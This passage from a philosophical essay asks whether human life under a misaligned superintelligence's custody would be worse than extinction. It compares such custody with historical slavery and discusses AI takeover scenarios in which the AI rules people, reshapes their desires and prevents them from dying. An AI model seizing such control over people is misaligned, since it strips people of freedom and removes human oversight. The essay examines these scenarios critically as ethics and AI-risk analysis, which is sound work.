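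Close management would also be worse for some people than for others. Some people's strongest reasons for living involve other people. A father who wants to see his daughter grow up could still do so if an AI planned his week. But a woman who had spent twenty years building a business or a political movement would lose what she cared about most.

Van Belle's *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) rates several futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. It rates an AI that helps people like a protective god, perhaps without their noticing, as "very good" for humans, a benevolent dictator as "good", a zookeeper as "very bad", and a conqueror that kills everyone as "horrible". Every future in which an AI rules over surviving humans is therefore rated better than extinction.

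The ratings are one author's judgement, and Van Belle does not argue for them. They are also for humanity as a whole, which makes the rating of the zookeeper scenario hard to interpret. Only some people survive in that scenario, so it may be rated very bad mainly because the rest die, and a survivor could still have a decent life.

### How custody would differ from slavery

Slaves could sometimes hope for release because human masters died, ran out of money or changed their minds, and free people elsewhere eventually helped to abolish slavery. A superintelligence need not age, and there might be nobody outside its power. The hope of release would then be a much weaker reason to go on living.

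It would be hard to know that custody was permanent, however. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a claim of permanence needs more than evidence of a long or severe loss. Bales notes that if there were several powerful AI systems, humans might ally with some against others. An AI's goals might also change over time.

Conditions under the AI might change for the worse. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1% chance that the AI frees everyone and a 1% chance that it kills everyone because it has found another use for the Earth. Captivity would then end in freedom only about 9% of the time. But the risk of being killed later does not make it better for someone to die now, because if the years in between are good, she is better off having them. The risk that the AI might start to torture people would count against living, because she would then face much more than a loss of freedom.

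Slaves could also resist. Douglass stopped the beatings by fighting Covey, and Garnet thought a general refusal to work offered a real hope of freedom. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares people trying to control a determined superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult. If resistance had no chance of success, it would lose its best justification, that it might free the rebels or other people.

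Slave owners needed their slaves' labour, but Van Belle thinks a superintelligence would have little use for forced labour because robots would be cheaper and more reliable. Bales similarly argues that AI systems in general have most reason to seek power over humans while they are strong enough to overpower us but still weak enough to benefit from our work or be threatened by our interference. A much more capable system might leave people alone.

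This removes the motive for much of the violence that Douglass and Jacobs described. It also removes the reason to keep people alive, so threatening to die rather than submit, as Diogenes did on the Athenians' behalf, would not deter a superintelligence.

People who could not resist would have no reason to be ashamed of submitting. In Hill's terms, a survivor who knew the AI had no right to rule her would be overpowered rather than servile. People who had handed over control in return for comfort would be in a worse position by Kant's standards because they would have made themselves dependent on someone else, though their grandchildren would not have agreed to the exchange.

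Custody could be easier to bear in some ways if the master were not human. Kolodny thinks having a master is wrong because it sets one person beneath another. A superintelligence might not be conscious, in which case it would not look down on anyone. It might resemble the gentle giant on the hill, who could overpower the people below but does not treat them as inferiors. Survivors could also keep much of what the slaves Patterson describes lost, because they could recognise one another's marriages, children and achievements, whatever the AI thought of them.

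A human master is better in other ways. Some masters felt pity or shame, and Ann Williams was able to sue hers. A superintelligence might have no pity or shame to appeal to, and survivors would have no higher authority to hear their case. Sparrow expects people to try to please the AI as dogs and cats try to please their owners, and to struggle to make plans while worrying about how it will respond. If he is right, even an AI that rarely interfered might cause constant anxiety.

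The first generation in custody would remember being free. Sommerville found that slaves who had experienced freedom seem to have been the most prone to suicidal thoughts, so this generation might suffer most. Later generations might be happier because they would have nothing to compare their lives with, but their happiness would be harder to interpret. Douglass thought that a contented slave was one whose master had kept him from thinking, and a superintelligence could do this far more thoroughly than any slave owner by shaping what people learned and wanted from birth.

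Krook expects people who leave their decisions to AI to lose the ability to make them. At the extreme, humanity would be like Nagel's brain-injured adult, who is left in the condition of a contented infant. People born into this condition would not have suffered his loss, but they would lack much that makes human life valuable. Any horror we feel at the idea of our descendants living like this is weak evidence that they would be better off dead, because we do not think that a contented infant would be.

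By then everyone who had lived both in freedom and in custody might have died, so nobody could compare the two from experience.

### When nobody can leave

McMahan argued that survival under domination, unlike destruction, leaves each person free to decide whether to go on living. A superintelligence that prevented people from dying would take away that choice.

Whether survival is better in total would then depend on how many people want to live and how good or bad each person's future would be. If those who want to live have futures worth 20 each and the others have futures worth −20, survival is better as long as more than half want to live. If the others have futures worth −60, survival is better only if more than three-quarters want to live. Evidence from people with locked-in syndrome suggests that many people can adapt to severe losses, so the proportion might be high. But those people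 still had families, carers and the protection of the law, and some may have taken comfort in knowing they could refuse treatment.

The length of a life in custody would matter more if people could not choose to end it. A superintelligence might be able to keep people alive for centuries. Suppose each of a woman's first hundred years in custody is worth 1 unit, but she then grows tired of life and each later year is worth −0.5. If she can refuse further treatment after a hundred years, her life in custody is worth 100. If the AI keeps her alive for a thousand years, it is worth −350. Her comforts stay the same throughout, and the AI interferes only with her wish to die. But her weariness is a form of suffering, so the case involves more than lost freedom.

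Someone who never wanted to leave would be affected much less. She would be in the same position as the contented servant, except that the AI's power over her would be more complete than the master's. Her daily life would be the same as if the AI had left the choice to her, and she would be worse off only on a theory that counts being trapped as bad in itself.

The AI might also alter people's desires so that nobody wanted to die. A count of preferences would then favour survival, but it would reflect what the AI had done to people rather than what they would have decided for themselves. Their lives might still be good, though we could not tell from their wish to keep living.

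Part of McMahan's argument holds even if the AI prevents people from ending their lives. If the AI might later allow it, those who want to die may eventually be able to choose death, while people who have already died can never choose to live. This advantage of survival gets smaller as the AI becomes less likely to relent, and it would have to be weighed against the suffering of those who wait.

The possibility of such a future does not give anyone now living a reason to die. Nobody knows whether a misaligned superintelligence will exist, or whether it would keep people alive or stop them from leaving. A person who died to avoid it would certainly lose whatever good their future held, and could no longer help to prevent it or look after the people who would live through it.

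The Cold War slogan may return in an AI race. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in such a race might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival. Losing control could lead to extinction or to human life in an AI's custody. An official who took this risk to avoid living under a foreign power might end up living under an AI that was much harder to remove. As Russell said of nuclear war, people in countries that had no part in the contest would share the consequences without having been asked.
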